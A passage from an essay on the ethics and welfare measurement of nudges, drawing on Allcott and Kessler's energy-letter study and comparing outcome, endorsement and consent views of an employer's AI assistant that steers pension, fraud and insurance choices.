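Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, asked people to put a price on a nudge they already knew. The nudge was a letter comparing a household's gas use with its neighbours' and suggesting ways to save energy. About 10,000 households in New York State were due to receive up to four letters over one winter. Allcott and Kessler then asked them in a survey to make seven choices between a cheque alone and a cheque with four more letters.

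Someone who chooses the letters plus $9 over $10 alone values the letters at $1 or more, while someone who chooses $9 alone over the letters plus $10 would give up at least $1 to avoid them. A lottery picked one of the seven questions, and the household received what it had chosen for that question, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, gives the average value of the letters as $2.80, but 34% of people preferred not to receive them even for free. Reminding people that the letters compared them with their neighbours reduced the average by $0.69. Saving energy also cost households about $2.10 in money, time, comfort and unpleasant feelings. After these costs, the net benefit of the letters was $0.77 per household. An evaluation that ignored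 the costs would have overstated the benefit by a factor of almost four.

In a draft of the same paper, Allcott and Kessler (2016) mention that 16 households had opted out of the letters by the following September. That is only about 1 in 600, even though about a third of people didn't want the letters.

The method works only if people know how the nudge affects them. People who have been reading the letters all winter plausibly do, which is one reason Allcott and Kessler valued only the second year. Employees who never noticed the ticked box can't put a price on it, so researchers would have to explain the steer first. They could then let employees choose, for their next decision, between options such as the same assistant with a $10 voucher and a facts-only assistant with a $5 voucher.

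Even an accurate price would not measure whether people endorse the choice. A person might enjoy the letters but regret living in a colder house, or resent the letters but be glad of the savings. Averaging prices also lets a few people who love a nudge offset several who dislike it. $5 means more to a poor household than to a rich one, so two people who dislike a nudge equally may name very different prices.

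### Three views of the trade-off

People can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether to use the strong steer. Some think a good enough outcome can outweigh a lack of endorsement. People misjudge risks and put off decisions, and they often suffer the consequences years later, as Owen did. Sunstein would add that an employer can't avoid influencing people and may as well do it helpfully.

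The usual objection is that designers make mistakes too. In *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, Hausman (2018) accepts that a wise, well-informed and properly motivated older sibling could often make better decisions for almost everyone, but asks whether governments, which don't employ such siblings, can do the same. An AI assistant may know more about fees than any employee, but the employer decides which plan the assistant favours and may have its own reasons for the choice.

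The chosen outcome may also omit something people care about, such as tobacco. Supporters of this view can add tobacco and the value of being in control to their measure. But the more of Marcus's own priorities they include, the harder it is to call an outcome good when he rejects it on reflection.

An alternative is to treat endorsement as a limit on acceptable steering, however good the average result. Ruth's lower fees don't compensate Marcus for a plan he would have refused. In Arad and Rubinstein's study, people who disliked a nudge tended to worry about manipulation and about governments later using similar methods for more controversial aims. A limit would help with both worries by ruling out steering that people reject once they understand it, but it would still allow some influence. Sunstein points out in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that an opponent of paternalism can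 still like some nudges, such as allergen warnings.

If the limit required everyone to endorse the result, it would forbid almost any steer, so someone has to pick a threshold. If at least 75% of moved choosers had to endorse the result, the steer towards plan A would fail at 56% and the steer towards plan B would pass at 80%. A non-inferiority test could instead check that endorsement hasn't fallen by more than an agreed amount. Whatever the threshold, critics can reply that leaving people alone also produces choices they don't endorse, such as Owen's. The best answer is that an employer is more responsible for regrets it causes than for regrets it fails to prevent. Many people find this answer convincing, though no experiment can prove it.

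The remaining view is that consent given in advance is enough. If a person agrees to a steer before it starts, the steer can't have caused her agreement, and she may know her own weaknesses better than anyone. *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy* describes people who chose a contract framed around losses because they expected it to make them work harder. Edna, the professor who never gets around to joining her pension plan, might similarly ask an assistant to keep nagging her until she joins.

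But consent covers only what people understood when they gave it. Someone who asks an assistant to help them find a cheap pension hasn't authorised it to play down tobacco investments, and an employee who clicks "I agree to personalised guidance" may not have read what it involves. People can also change their minds, so they need a way to withdraw. Researchers could test how well consent predicts endorsement by asking employees for consent, then randomly giving those who agree either the steering assistant or the facts-only one. If the steered employees endorse their plans much less often than the others, their consent was a poor guide to what they would accept.

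### A serious loss and a few dollars

Suppose Marcus is about to transfer $80,000 of savings to a scheme that the assistant has correctly identified as a fraud. He is furious when the assistant displays a stark warning, preselects "Keep my savings where they are", and makes him wait a day before he can go ahead.

Anyone who puts outcomes first will approve of the steer. Those who treat endorsement as a limit will usually agree, because Marcus will almost certainly be glad of the delay once he has seen the evidence. He would give a terrible satisfaction rating while angry, but his anger isn't a considered judgement. The steer is harder to justify on the consent view, since he never agreed to it. Supporters of that view could presume that he would have agreed, as doctors do when they treat unconscious patients, but they would then be relying on a prediction of what he would endorse, not on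 his consent.

High stakes don't always strengthen the case for steering people towards better outcomes. Sunstein's undecided patient also faces a serious loss, but its severity depends on how he weighs a longer life against the risks of surgery. A doctor who steered him towards whichever option had the better survival rate would be making that judgement for him. The fraud case is easier because nobody wants to lose their savings to a thief, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between competing values.

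Now suppose the assistant uses a ticked box and a flattering description to move people from phone insurance that costs $65 a year to an equivalent policy that costs $60. The switch saves only $5 a year, so if employees would pay even $6 a year to choose without being pushed, the steer leaves them worse off. Respecting endorsement as a limit here means giving up only $5 a year per employee. Answers of "I don't mind either way" shouldn't count as objections, though. Consent works well for decisions like this, because an employee can tell the assistant once to pick the cheapest equivalent policy every year, see what it picked, and cancel the instruction at any time.

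The pension falls between these cases. Plan A saves $100 a year after the joining fee, people can reasonably disagree about tobacco, and an employee who picks the more expensive plan can switch later. None of this justifies overriding what people would think on reflection, so endorsement should limit how hard the employer pushes. Reasoned advice is the best of the three assistants here. It raises plan A's share by 10 points, compared with 17 for the strong steer, and leaves fewer than half as many people in plan A who don't endorse the choice. Employees who want a harder push can ask for one.
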